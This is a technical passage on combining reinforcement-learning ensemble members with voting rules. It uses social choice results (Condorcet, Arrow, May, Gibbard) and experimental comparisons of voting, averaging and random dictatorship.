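An ensemble could satisfy independence by comparing actions two at a time and ignoring the rest. With two options, plurality and Borda both reduce to majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule for two options accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when a voter switches sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out this result alongside the difficulty that Nicolas de Condorcet had published in 1785, which is that the pairwise results may not fit together. Take three members with these rankings:

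- Member 1: A > B > C
- Member 2: B > C > A
- Member 3: C > A > B

Suppose three members rank three actions, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If each of three members ranked three actions at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle like this. Members that share a goal usually have similar rankings, so cycles are probably rarer among them.

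A cycle can cost the ensemble reward. Let each member value its first choice at 2, its middle choice at 1 and its last choice at 0. The ensemble starts with A and votes on a series of swaps, each of which costs every member 0.1:

| Vote | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | −2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | Swap |
| Swap C for B | +0.9 | +0.9 | −2.1 | Swap |
| Swap B for A | +0.9 | −2.1 | +0.9 | Swap |
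| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | |

The ensemble is back at A, and every member has lost 0.3. Refusing every swap would have been better for all three members, so the ensemble fails the Pareto test. An ensemble that adds Q-values would refuse the first swap, because that swap lowers the total by 0.3.

The series works only if the members don't foresee the later votes. If they know that all three votes are coming, they can reason backwards. An ensemble that holds B at the last vote will end up with A, so the middle vote is effectively between keeping C and ending with A. Members 2 and 3 prefer C, so the ensemble makes one swap and stops. Members trained by egocentric Q-learning lack this foresight because each assumes that it will decide the later votes itself.

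Foresight doesn't protect the ensemble from every such series. Suppose it can first pay 0.1 per member to keep A permanently. If it declines, it can take B permanently, and if it declines that too, it votes between A and C. C would win the last vote, so the middle vote is effectively between B and C, and B would win. The first vote is therefore effectively between paying to keep A and getting B, and members 1 and 3 prefer A even after the fee. The ensemble pays, although it could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

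### Arrow's theorem and modular agents

Borda avoids cycles but violates independence, and pairwise majority satisfies independence but can cycle. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from the middle of the twentieth century, explains why neither rule has both properties. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states that with three or more alternatives, any aggregation rule that satisfies Pareto, independence and transitivity must be dictatorial. The theorem also assumes universality, meaning that the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings. A rule is dictatorial if one member's strict preferences always become the group's.

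May's result explains part of Arrow's theorem. Independence makes each pair of actions a separate two-way election. If the rule treats members alike and actions alike and responds positively to votes, each election must be a majority vote, and Condorcet's three rankings then produce a cycle. Arrow showed that unequal treatment doesn't solve the problem unless one member decides everything.

In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied Arrow's theorem to agents built from separate learning members. They argued that members often have conflicting goals, and that methods designed for a shared goal fail in those cases. Their impossibility result, described earlier, adds scale invariance to Arrow's premises because members report Q-values instead of the rankings that Arrow's voters report.

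The theorem applies even to numerical Q-values if each member's scale and zero point are arbitrary. Member 1 values L at 5 and M at 4. A change of units and zero point can turn those numbers into 1 and 0, or 500 and 0, so only their order is preserved. If R is included, such changes also preserve the fact that M lies four-fifths of the way from R to L. But a rule that uses this fact to compare L with M depends on R's value, which violates independence. Variance voting and other methods that normalize each member's values all use this kind of relative spacing at the expense of independence.

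An ensemble can escape Arrow's theorem by using information that is comparable between members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen took the need for such information as the lesson of Arrow's result, while Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen's position is clearly right for a same-goal ensemble, because scale invariance has no purpose there and the plain sum satisfies every other premise. In a different-goal ensemble, the sum escapes the theorem only once someone has supplied an exchange rate between the members' values.

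If all Q-values are positive and zero has a real meaning, such as what the member gets when the ensemble does nothing, the ensemble can multiply the members' Q-values for each action and choose the action with the highest product. Multiplying one member's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same action wins. The rule also satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. It fails the premises of the 2006 result, as Simpkins and Isbell list them, only because universality also covers members with zero or negative values. However, adding a constant to one member's values can still change which action wins.

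Universality is the easiest premise to relax. Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't occur with an odd number of members if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the actions can be placed along a line so that each member's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its favourite. L, M and R fit such a line, but Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's rankings don't. If rankings of three actions are single-peaked, no member ranks the middle action last, but in Condorcet's rankings each of A, B and C is last for some member. Preferences over speeds are often single-peaked, but preferences over steering angles may not be, because a member facing an obstacle can prefer both left and right to straight ahead.

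Without independence, the engineer's original choice of action list affects the outcome, even if the list never changes while the agent runs. Deleting the actions that are worse for everyone is not enough. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a third ethical theory that favours the doomsday action would bring it back onto the ballot, even if that theory had only a tiny credence.

Bhat and colleagues proposed scheduling the members instead of merging their preferences. An arbitrator decides which member should control the agent, and the programmer explicitly states the trade-offs between the members' jobs. They called the arbitrator a "benevolent dictator" but left its algorithm unspecified. Simpkins and Isbell later supplied one in Arbi-Q, and they acknowledge that it relaxes non-dictatorship if the arbitrator counts as a member. In their rabbit example, the arbitrator received a reward of 1 for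 a step with food, 0.5 for an ordinary step and 0 for meeting the wolf, so one meal offsets one capture relative to ordinary steps. Scheduling therefore still requires an exchange rate, but the programmer can see and change it.

Gupta and colleagues describe two older schedulers that depend on the scale of each member's values. Top-Q gives control to the member with the highest Q-value, and W-learning gives it to the member that would lose the most value if its preferred action weren't taken. In the three-member example, both choose member 3 and play R, but if member 3's values are halved, both play L. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) let selfish policies bid for the right to act, with bids that reflect the urgency of the current state. Bids also need a common scale, but here the objectives all come from one family, such as reaching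 different targets, which makes urgency easier to compare.

### Voting in each state or on whole policies

All of these rules hold a new vote in every state. An ensemble could instead vote once, on a complete policy, and the two procedures can give opposite results. Take three equally important states with two actions, Y and N, and five members:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
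| Member 1 | Y | N | N |
| Member 2 | N | Y | N |
| Member 3 | N | N | Y |
| Member 4 | Y | Y | Y |
| Member 5 | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y |

Each member earns 1 for every state in which the ensemble follows its vote. Majority voting in each state produces YYY. Members 1, 2 and 3 each earn only 1 from YYY but would earn 2 from NNN, so three of the five members prefer the opposite outcome. This is known as Anscombe's paradox.

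YYY earns the members 9 in total and NNN earns 6, so NNN's majority win over YYY doesn't imply that the ensemble should play NNN. Majority voting on whole policies also produces a Condorcet cycle, with policies in place of actions. YNN beats NNN by three votes to two, YYN beats YNN, and YYY beats YYN, because each change follows the majority in one state. But NNN beats YYY, which completes the cycle.

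State-by-state majorities can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose an ensemble has three members and faces three states, and in each state switching actions would give two members 1 unit each and take 4 from the third, with a different loser each time. Every switch passes by two votes to one, but together the switches leave every member 2 units worse off. Vetoes in each state had the opposite problem, because they blocked switches that together would have helped everyone.

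### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues measure a policy's rank by volume in the set of possible occupancy measures, so members can vote on whole policies without listing them all. This set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, because occupancy measures must satisfy linear conditions. Let Fᵢ(π) be the share of the polytope's volume in which member i's return is no higher than under π. This is the probability that π is at least as good for member i as a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. Rescaling a member's rewards doesn't change Fᵢ(π).

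In the three-member example there is one state, a policy is a lottery over L, M and R, and the polytope is a triangle. The volumes are:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.27 | 1 |

The volume version of Borda picks the policy with the highest total, which is M even when lotteries are included. Ordinary Borda picked L from the same Q-values. Volume reflects how good M is within each member's own range, which a ranking of three actions leaves out. The result still depends on the action list. If the engineer splits L into three equivalent actions, policies that resemble L fill more of the polytope, and M's total falls to 1.99 while L's stays at 2.

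Plurality is much harder to compute at this level. Each member votes for every policy that gives it its highest possible return, and the policy with the most votes wins. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the winner is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. With n members, efficient algorithms can't even guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best possible vote count, or about a tenth for 100 members. The problem remains NP-hard if members approve every policy with Fᵢ above a threshold greater than 7/8. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues use integer programming, with one yes-or-no variable per member. They leave the complexity of Borda open and give an approximate integer program for it.

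A fairness criterion is easier to compute. A policy is q-quantile fair if Fᵢ is at least q for every member. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves q = 1/e, about 37%, whatever the rewards and the number of members. The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Returns are linear in occupancy, so for each member the policies no better than the central one fill one side of such a cut and make up at least 1/e of the volume.

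With one state and three actions, the guarantee is (2/3)² = 44%. It can't be improved. If three members each want to avoid a different action, at least one of them faces its bad action a third of the time or more, and only 44% of lotteries are that bad for it or worse. (The proof in the paper has each member wanting a different action, which would give 56%, so the rewards need the opposite sign.)

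The central policy does not depend on the members' rewards, and in the example it plays L, M and R at random. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest q that any policy can reach. M alone reaches 0.67, while the best policy plays M 94% of the time and R 6%, which raises q to 0.71. Under this criterion the ensemble strictly prefers a lottery between M and R to either action. An expected-utility maximizer never does that, so the rule fails the lottery test.

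Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses could be normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 243 states. The ensemble could inspect at most one warehouse per step, and the others tended to deteriorate. Each member's rewards depended on certain warehouses, and its penalties were multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of members. The table gives averages over ten random instances. The Gini index is 0 when all members do equally well relative to their own best and worst returns. Nash welfare is the product of the members' returns, so it falls sharply if any member's return is very low.

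| Rule | Gini, 5 members | Nash welfare, 5 members | Gini, 10 members | Nash welfare, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, threshold 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda by volume | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five members, each member's reward depended on a different warehouse, and with ten, on a random subset of warehouses. The sum did badly because one member had almost no effect on it. The rule that helps the worst-off member also did poorly, since which member counts as worst-off depends on the units of reward too. The highest-quantile rule gave the most equal results in both cases, though Borda had higher Nash welfare with ten members.

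These results are good evidence that volume-based rules withstand mismatched scales, which were a deliberate part of the experiment. They are weaker evidence against adding returns in general, because Alamdari and colleagues scored every rule on returns rescaled to each member's range, but the only sum they tested used raw returns.

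## How voting and averaging perform when all members share one goal

The inspection experiment evaluated rules partly by how fairly they treated members with different rewards. When all members share one reward, fairness is no longer a criterion, and each member's vote is a guess at which action is best under that reward.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who described majority cycles, also worked out when guesses like these combine well. His jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) calls a cornerstone of social choice theory, concerns an odd number of voters and two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For n voters the accuracy is

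P = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right 31% of the time, exactly four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If p is 0.4 instead, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

Plurality voting extends this result to more than two actions. With three actions, if members vote independently and each picks the best action 40% of the time and each wrong action 30% of the time, the vote becomes almost certain to select the best action as the ensemble grows.

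A majority is also more likely to be right when its lead is larger. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). If each member is right with probability p = 0.7, that is 99% for a 5–0 vote, 93% for 4–1 and 70% for 3–2, which is no better than a single member's opinion.

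*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on a language model that used voting to solve a 20-disk puzzle requiring over a million steps. At each step, the system sampled answers until one led by three votes. If each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and errors were independent, a model that sampled only one answer per step would almost certainly fail before the end, but voting would choose a wrong answer only about once in a billion steps.

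### Members that make the same mistakes

Independence is the hard condition to meet, because members trained on the same task tend to find the same states difficult. Suppose each member is right 90% of the time in six states out of ten, and 40% of the time in the other four, where something misleads most of them into choosing the wrong action. Each member is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five members is right only 72% of the time, and a majority vote of a hundred and one only 61%. The larger ensemble does worse because its majority is almost always right in the easy states but almost always wrong in the misleading ones.

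Recent tests of language models show that shared errors can shrink the gain from voting or even make the vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers that used the same underlying model with different inputs had accuracies of 85% to 87%, and their majority vote reached 87.7%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 94%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On the questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting has no way to identify which model is right.

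*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the loss by comparing the real majority with the majority of simulated judges that keep their own error patterns but vote independently. The simulation accounts for some questions being harder than others, so the gap reflects only the dependence that difficulty doesn't explain. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to choose how many votes a proposal should need when wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. An ensemble could likewise require more than a bare majority before taking a risky action.

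Training can also make voters' errors dependent. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes a single answer more accurate, but it also concentrates the model on approaches that already earn reward, so repeated samples make the same mistakes and the majority vote gets worse. Dividing the same amount of training among several adapters, which are small sets of added weights, produced better votes than giving it all to one.

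### When votes beat averages

The jury theorem compares a majority vote with a single member's choice, not with an average of the members' estimates. If two actions' true values differ by 1, and five members estimate that difference with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, each member alone picks the better action 69% of the time. A majority vote raises this to 83%. Averaging the estimates raises it to 87%, because averaging also takes into account the size of each estimated difference.

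If one member's training has failed and it estimates that the better action is worse by 20, the average is almost always wrong, because the other four estimates favor the better action by a total of only about 4. The vote is still right 64% of the time. The better rule therefore depends on whether the members make ordinary errors or occasionally make very large ones.

The best-known early comparison is Wiering and van Hasselt's 2008 paper, which combined five learning algorithms in five mazes. The first maze was simple, while the others changed over time or hid part of the state. Majority voting and Boltzmann multiplication did best overall. Rank voting and Boltzmann addition did not beat the single algorithms, and in the last maze plain Q-learning had the best final score of the tabulated methods. Faußer and Schwenker (2014), in *Selective Neural Network Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*,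 inferred from these results that single Q-learners seemed to beat committees on the harder problems.

Wiering and van Hasselt tuned the exponent in Boltzmann multiplication separately for each maze, and 0.2 was best in every one. With five members, raising the product of their probabilities to the power 0.2 gives the geometric mean. If all five give an action a probability of 0.7 against one alternative, the geometric mean leaves it at 0.7, while the plain product raises it to 0.99, as if their judgments were independent. Members that learn from the same experience are not independent, so the milder rule makes sense, but the exponent also controls how much the ensemble explores, and the tuning may reflect that instead.

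None of these four rules averages Q-values. Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared averaging with voting directly. Their agent had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. The networks learned from fixed sets of random attempts, each lasting about six steps before the pole fell. A policy counted as successful if it could repeatedly keep the pole up for 3,000 steps. Hans and Udluft used two designs, a shallow network with four layers and a deep one with ten. With 100 random attempts as training data, a single shallow network succeeded on 37 of 50 data sets and a single deep one on 24. The ensembles did better:

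| Ensemble | Successes by voting | Successes by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 20 shallow networks | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 20 deep networks | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| 20 of each | 50 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Hans and Udluft conclude that voting is superior, but in their results voting and averaging performed about equally with shallow networks. Voting won all 12 comparisons that mixed shallow and deep networks, which covered four ensemble sizes and three amounts of data. Adding 20 deep networks to 20 shallow ones slightly improved voting's results and left averaging with six fewer successes.

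Hans and Udluft suggest two reasons, which they did not test separately: the networks' Q-values may have different ranges, or one very bad network may dominate the average. The ranges can differ even when every member has the same reward. Exact Q-values for the same later behaviour would be identical, but Q-learning trains each estimate towards the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy numbers is usually too high. If two actions are both worth 1 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the higher estimate averages 1.05. When every update repeats this error, it builds up to 0.95 at γ = 0.95, the discount factor they used. A network with three times as much noise builds up three times the error.

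Overestimation does harm only when it is uneven across actions, because raising all of a member's values equally adds the same amount to every action's total. Each member most overestimates the actions that lead to states where its estimates are noisiest, and these states differ between members.

Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2021), in *SEERL*, go further and say that Q-values from independently trained algorithms can't be compared at all, which is why they use majority voting. That is too strong. Faußer and Schwenker trained 100 networks from random starting weights, drew ensembles from them and found that the better rule depended on the task:

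| Task | One network | 5, averaging | 5, voting | 50, averaging | 50, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen mazes, total reward | 13.87 | 14.44 | 14.62 | 14.69 | 14.85 |
| SZ-Tetris, rows cleared | 129.7 | 147.0 | 140.8 | 149.7 | 150.8 |

In SZ-Tetris, a hard version of Tetris with only the S-shaped and Z-shaped pieces, averaging was clearly better than voting with five members, especially early in training, when it cleared 128 rows and voting cleared 110. This is probably because a piece can go in up to 17 places on an empty board, so five members often vote for different placements and a tie-break decides. With 50 members, the two rules performed about equally. Faußer and Schwenker got a further small gain from either rule by keeping only the networks whose Q-values were most consistent with their own predictions for the next state.

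### Members with different shaping rewards

In the shaping experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues, every member had its own reward, but all the rewards had the same optimal policies, so the members still shared a goal. In one test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One shaping reward encouraged it to move right, another to gain height and a third to gain speed. The first was deliberately flawed, because the car had to back away from the goal before it could reach it.

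Over 1,000 runs, an ensemble that voted between two members, one shaped for position and the other for height, outperformed both. Early on, the ensemble followed the position member, which learned quickly, then switched to the height member when the position member stopped improving. Adding the speed member, the best of the three, brought the ensemble up to that member's performance but not above it. Rank voting did slightly better than majority voting, but the difference was not statistically significant.

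All the members learned from the same random driving, so the vote did not affect their training data. This makes the experiment a clean test of how to combine members, but Harutyunyan and colleagues did not compare voting with averaging. In theory, averaging would also work once training had finished. A shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change. Large shaping rewards would distort the average only while the estimates were still wrong, though that is also when faster learning is useful.

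### When the rule also chooses the training data

In other experiments the ensemble acts while its members are still learning, so the rule decides which parts of the environment they get to see. Chourasia and Singla trained ensembles of ten members for 2 million steps in small grid worlds, with 48 random maps for each task. The agent earned a reward only if it finished the task, by reaching a goal or finding the right key, for example. The scores are averages over the 48 maps:

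| Task | Averaging | Rank voting | Majority voting | One member sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and key | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Six rooms | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Key in a corridor | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Obstructed maze | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Each score in the table is the highest smoothed reward reached during training, and an ensemble that never finds the goal has nothing to learn from. The table therefore measures exploration. It can't show that averaging combines trained members badly, or which rule would do best with ten trained members, because each rule produced members with different experience.

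Exploring by sampling one ensemble member per episode can make the individual members perform worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ten members on shared data in 55 Atari games. In most games, a typical member performed worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data. Lin and colleagues attributed this to each member having generated only a tenth of its training data and learning poorly from the rest. To check this explanation, they trained pairs of agents on identical data, 90% of it generated by one agent and 10% by the other. The agent that had generated 10% did much worse.

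Letting the ten members vote at test time often made up for the loss, but not in every game. Lin and colleagues measured the vote and a randomly chosen member using the same trained members, so the comparison isolates the effect of voting. In most of the games where the ensemble beat the lone agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent. The benefit in those games came mainly from the vote, although earlier papers had credited better exploration.

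The jury theorem shows why a group vote may or may not beat a single, more accurate voter. Five independent voters who are each right 65% of the time reach 76% by majority vote and beat a lone voter who is right 70% of the time. At 60% each, they reach only 68% and lose. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, smaller ensembles and shared network layers made the members individually better but also more alike, so voting helped less. To address this, they had each network also predict the other members' values. This improved the members while keeping them distinct, and it gave the best voting results of the methods they compared.

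Saphal and colleagues also found that too much diversity hurts. In their tests, independently trained policies chose such different actions that a majority vote couldn't find a good one. Hans and Udluft, by contrast, got better results by mixing two network designs. Diversity helps a vote when members make different mistakes but still mostly agree on the right action.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

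Much recent work combines values instead of votes. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) surveys ensembles in deep reinforcement learning. Many of the methods it lists use the members' mean or lowest Q-value, and only a few use majority voting. Taking the lowest value guards against overestimation. If the members had different goals, the reason to use the same formula would be that it favours whichever member is worst off.

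Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged five large networks and tested them on 26 Atari games after about two hours' worth of play in each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play, the results were:

| Agent | Parameters | Score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One enlarged network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
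| Five networks, averaged | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The score is the mean of the middle half of all runs, so a few very easy games can't dominate it. The ensemble beat the single network in only 15 of the 26 games, which makes the gain modest. The comparison with the enlarged network is stronger evidence, since both had about 200 million parameters and the ensemble needed much less computing time.

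Averaging works here partly because each network learns towards a target computed from the average of all five, using the action with the highest average value in the next state. This keeps their values on one scale and makes every member evaluate what the ensemble will do, as empathic planning requires. Feigenbaum and colleagues gave each network its own store of past experience and its own way of choosing what to relearn, to keep the errors from becoming too similar. The benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration, which may be why averaging during training did well here but badly in the grid worlds.

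A different approach is to work out which member to trust in each situation. Song, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong*, used a language model to sort the states of an Atari game into a few situations and recorded each member's average reward in each one. During play, the language model identified the situation every 30 steps and gave control to the member with the best record in it. The members were weak agents that differed only in their random seeds. Out of 13 games, the number in which each method's average score beat the best single agent was:

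| Method | Games |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 5 |
| Rank voting | 6 |
| Summed action probabilities | 6 |
| Boltzmann addition | 6 |
| Boltzmann multiplication | 8 |
| Language-model selector | 12 |

The fixed rules are less reliable here than the early papers suggest, although the best single agent is a demanding standard, because finding it requires testing every member. Scores on individual games are also very noisy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the selector averaged 1,116 points and the best single agent 874, but with five runs each, that gap is smaller than its standard error of about 290. Winning 12 of 13 games is stronger evidence than any one of those wins. The selector also had data on how much reward each member had earned in similar situations, which the voting rules lacked.

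### Why these scores don't carry over to different goals

All of these experiments judge the ensemble by one reward. When members have different goals, no single score determines which rule is best, and p in the jury theorem has no meaning because there is no correct action for the members to find. A 4–1 vote then shows only that four members prefer an action that the fifth does not, and the 93% chance that the majority is right no longer applies.

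Changes that improve accuracy when members share a goal have different effects when their goals differ. Training another copy of member 1, which adds a little evidence in a same-goal ensemble, gives member 1's goal a second vote. Removing the members with the least consistent Q-values may remove the only member that represents a particular goal. The language-model selector would need an exchange rate between its members' rewards to compare their records.

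## Sampling one member's policy as random dictatorship

An ensemble that picks a member at random draws member i with probability wᵢ and does what that member prefers. It never compares one member's values with another's, so the values don't need a common scale. When an agent makes a series of decisions, an engineer also has to decide how long the drawn member stays in control. The ensemble can draw once per episode and follow the same member to the end, or it can draw again at every step.

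### Drawing once per episode or at every step

If the ensemble draws at every step, its probability of taking action a in state s is

π̄(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

Drawing a new member at every step gives the linear pool of the members' policies, π̄. With equal weights and Boltzmann policies, this is Boltzmann addition. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so an observer couldn't tell the ensemble from a single agent that follows π̄. If the member is instead drawn once per episode, that draw determines which policy the ensemble follows in every later state.

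Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with one goal three steps to the left and another three steps to the right, and has only three steps to reach either. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a chain of this shape to explain exploration. Member 1 always walks left and member 2 always walks right. If the ensemble draws one member at the start and follows it throughout, the agent always reaches a goal. If the ensemble draws again at every step, the agent reaches a goal only when it draws the same member all three times, which has probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. With ten steps to each goal and a ten-step limit, the chance falls to 1 in 512. Without a limit, an agent that draws at every step in the three-step corridor takes nine steps on average to reach a goal, instead of three.

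This loss occurs even when the members' goals don't conflict. If both ends are worth 1 to both members, either policy alone returns 1, but drawing between them at every step cuts the expected return to 0.25 (ignoring discounting). If each member values only its own end, drawing once gives each an expected 0.5 and drawing at every step gives each 0.125, so drawing at every step fails the Pareto test.

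Drawing a member at every step can still be better than drawing once per episode when members get stuck in different places. Suppose the agent has to leave room A and then room B. Member 1 leaves A but stands still in B, and member 2 does the reverse. Drawing once per episode always fails because neither member can finish alone, while drawing at every step gets the agent out of both rooms in four steps on average.

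A badly trained member affects more episodes when the ensemble draws a member at every step than when it draws one per episode. If one member in a hundred prefers a disastrous action in every state, drawing once per episode lets it act in 1% of episodes, while drawing at every step picks it at least once in 95% of 300-step episodes.

Egocentric Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the member will choose all later actions itself, and drawing only once also makes this assumption true. Suppose the corridor also has an exit in the middle, worth 0.5 to member 1, whose goal on the left is worth 1. At γ = 0.9, member 1's Q-value is higher for heading to the goal than for taking the exit. If a member is drawn at every step, heading to the goal is a mistake, because member 1 has only a one-in-four chance of controlling the next two steps as well.

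### Averaging occupancy measures

When the ensemble draws once per episode, its chance of being in state s and taking action a at any given time is the weighted average of the members' chances. Adding these up over time, with discounting, gives

d_mix(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s, a)

Drawing once therefore averages the members' occupancy measures, while drawing at every step averages their policies. Because return is linear in occupancy, drawing once gives the weighted average of the members' returns, whatever the reward function. Drawing at every step doesn't guarantee this, and in the corridor it gives a lower return than either member's policy.

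A single stationary policy, with no memory of any draw, can have the same occupancy measure as the mixture. Dividing each entry of d_mix by the total for its state, as Alamdari and colleagues do, gives that policy:

π_mix(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s)

where dᵢ(s) is the share of discounted time that member i spends in state s. The linear pool weights every member by wᵢ in every state. This policy also weights each member by how often it gets there. If member 1 spends 30% of its time in a state and goes left, and member 2 spends 10% of its time there and goes right, then with equal wᵢ the policy goes left with probability 0.75. The linear pool would go left half the time.

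In the corridor, both members visit the starting point equally often, so π_mix goes left or right from there with equal probability. Only member 1 ever visits the positions to the left, so π_mix keeps going left from them. It always reaches a goal, because the agent's position shows which direction it took at the start.

If the members' paths cross, the current state no longer identifies which member was drawn, and the two ensembles can behave differently even though their occupancies are equal. Suppose both members pass through the same two states. Member 1 takes action A and then B, and member 2 takes B and then A. In each state π_mix chooses A or B with equal probability, so half the time it takes the same action twice, which neither member ever does. The two ensembles still have the same expected return for every Markov reward with the same discount factor, so the difference matters only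 for goals that depend on the combination of actions.

### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship protects the ensemble against members that misreport their preferences. A ballot matters only if the ensemble draws it, and the ensemble then adopts that ballot's first choice, so a member can only lose by naming something other than its favourite. Under Borda, a member can gain by misreporting. In the three-member example, L wins with 4 points to M's 3. If member 3 ranks M first instead of R, M ties with L, and breaking the tie by coin toss raises member 3's expected value from 0 to 2.

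Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that very few rules have this protection. His theorem covers all rules that take rankings without ties and return a lottery over a finite set of alternatives. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise its expected utility with a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are and whatever utilities lie behind its true ranking. Every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over "unilateral" rules, in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and "duple" rules, in which only two fixed alternatives can win. For example, drawing two actions at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules.

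The random draw may produce two actions that every member ranks below a third. To prevent either from being chosen, we can require that a dominated alternative, one that every voter ranks below the same other alternative, never win. With at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof rule that meets this requirement picks a dictator at random with fixed probabilities. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. The probabilities may differ between voters, but they must be equal if the rule is also to treat all voters alike.

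The ban on ties matters for ensembles, because a member trained only to avoid a wolf has no preference between most actions when the wolf is far away. A simple remedy is to draw the members in random order and let each one break the ties left by those before it. This remains strategy-proof and never picks a dominated action. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension to ties satisfies a stronger efficiency condition on lotteries, even with a much weaker form of strategy-proofness. Tolerating a few dominated outcomes adds few attractive alternatives. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), the more efficient a strategy-proof rule has to be, the closer it must be to random dictatorship.

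Gibbard's voters submit only rankings, whereas ensemble members have Q-values. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that even if voters report utilities, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that always adopts an alternative when it is everyone's favourite. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof for three or more alternatives, with each voter's utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1. It also shows that other rules become possible if any two different utilities must differ by some minimum amount, but these rules approach random dictatorship as the minimum shrinks.

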